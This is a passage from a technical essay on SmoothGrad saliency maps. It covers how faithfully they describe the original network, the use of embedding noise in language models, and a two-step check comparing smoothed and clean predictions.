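These findings don't conflict, because "faithful" has more than one meaning. For example, at x = π/50, the rippled line x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a plain slope of −4 but a smoothed slope of 1 for σ = 0.1.

| Change in x | Actual change in the score | Predicted by the plain slope | Predicted by the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.126 (one full ripple) | 0.126 | −0.503 | 0.126 |

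Both columns of predictions concern the original model f. The plain slope is accurate for the small step and the smoothed slope for the large one, so SmoothGrad can describe f better than f's own gradient does. This is why moderate smoothing can improve pixel-flipping results while moving the map away from the plain gradient. Too much smoothing removes variation that matters at the scale of the test, and Yeh and colleagues found that infidelity rose again at large noise levels.

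A user should therefore choose σ to match the size of the changes they want to know about. The usual 10 to 20% of the pixel range came from judging which maps looked best, and doesn't correspond to any particular question about the network.

### Noise in language models

Choosing σ is harder for text because a word can't be changed slightly the way a shade of grey can. A language model first turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds SmoothGrad's noise to these embeddings. A noisy embedding usually matches no word, so f_σ averages the model's output over inputs that the model never receives in normal use.

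The result is one score per embedding dimension. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) combines these into one score per word by multiplying the gradient by the embedding and summing the products. This word score is no longer a derivative with respect to anything a user could change in the text.

*GrAInS* (2025) compares the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for finding influential tokens in language models and in models that also take images. Integrated Gradients gave the most reliable attributions for both kinds of model.

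*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to embeddings to defend a deployed model against malicious prompts. According to the paper, larger noise that is equally strong in all directions may change an embedding's direction, which can carry much of its meaning. One of the paper's alternatives adds noise only along the embedding's direction, which changes its length but not its direction. The same concern applies to SmoothGrad on text, since σ must be large enough to smooth the gradient but small enough to preserve the meaning of the words.

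### When explaining f_σ is acceptable

One defence of SmoothGrad is that the variation it removes may be meaningless. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) relies on this idea to show how a picture would have to change to get a different label. It trains a smoother surrogate classifier so that following the gradient produces meaningful edits rather than the imperceptible changes that fool a network.

But variation that means nothing to people can still determine what a network does, and adversarial attacks exploit it. SmoothGrad would remove the fine-scale variation that explains why a network misread a manipulated image. In the example at the start of this section, smoothing would hide that the model had memorised a single point.

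Training can also bring f and f_σ closer together. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, and the softplus networks of Mehrpanah and colleagues lost little detail under smoothing. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that combining adversarial training with a smoothing block did not make maps less faithful in a pixel-removal test. People building a network can use these measures, but an auditor examining a finished model can't, because the retrained network would be a different model.

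Training on noisy inputs also aligns the outputs of the original and smoothed models more directly than their gradients. The gradients can still differ when the outputs are close, just as the zigzag function from the first section stays close to a straight line but has very different slopes.

The objection does not apply if f_σ is the deployed classifier. SmoothGrad then explains the model that makes the decision, provided it uses the same score and noise level as the deployed system. The system must also average scores instead of counting votes, since gradients of votes are zero. If the system averages over a fixed set of 50 noise vectors, SmoothGrad with those same vectors gives its exact gradient.

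### Comparing the predictions first

*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), which criticises an explanation method for altering the model it explains, recommends leaving the model unchanged where possible. Otherwise, one should make sure that the altered model is sufficiently similar to the original. For SmoothGrad, a first check costs almost nothing, because computing the gradients already requires running the network on every noisy copy:

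1. Save the scores of all classes for each noisy copy.
2. Average them to estimate f_σ(x), and compare the top class and its score with the network's output on the clean image.
3. If the top classes differ, do not use the map to explain the prediction. Lower σ and repeat.

With 50 copies, an average probability is within 0.19 of its true value with 95% confidence. This margin is small enough to detect a drop from 0.9 to 0.3, but not from 0.9 to 0.8. With 1,000 copies, the margin is 0.04, and the extra copies need only forward passes.

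This check can pass even when the map does not describe f, as the zigzag shows. If the two scores differ by at most η everywhere along a line, and the slope of their difference changes at a rate of at most B, then their slopes along that line differ by at most √(2ηB). A ReLU network has no finite B, so close scores do not guarantee close gradients. The scores can also differ while the gradients agree, as with f(x) = x², where smoothing raises the score by σ² and leaves the slope unchanged.

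A map that passes therefore needs a second test on f, the original network. The user can change the highest-ranked features by the amount they care about and compare the resulting change in f's output with the change the map predicts.
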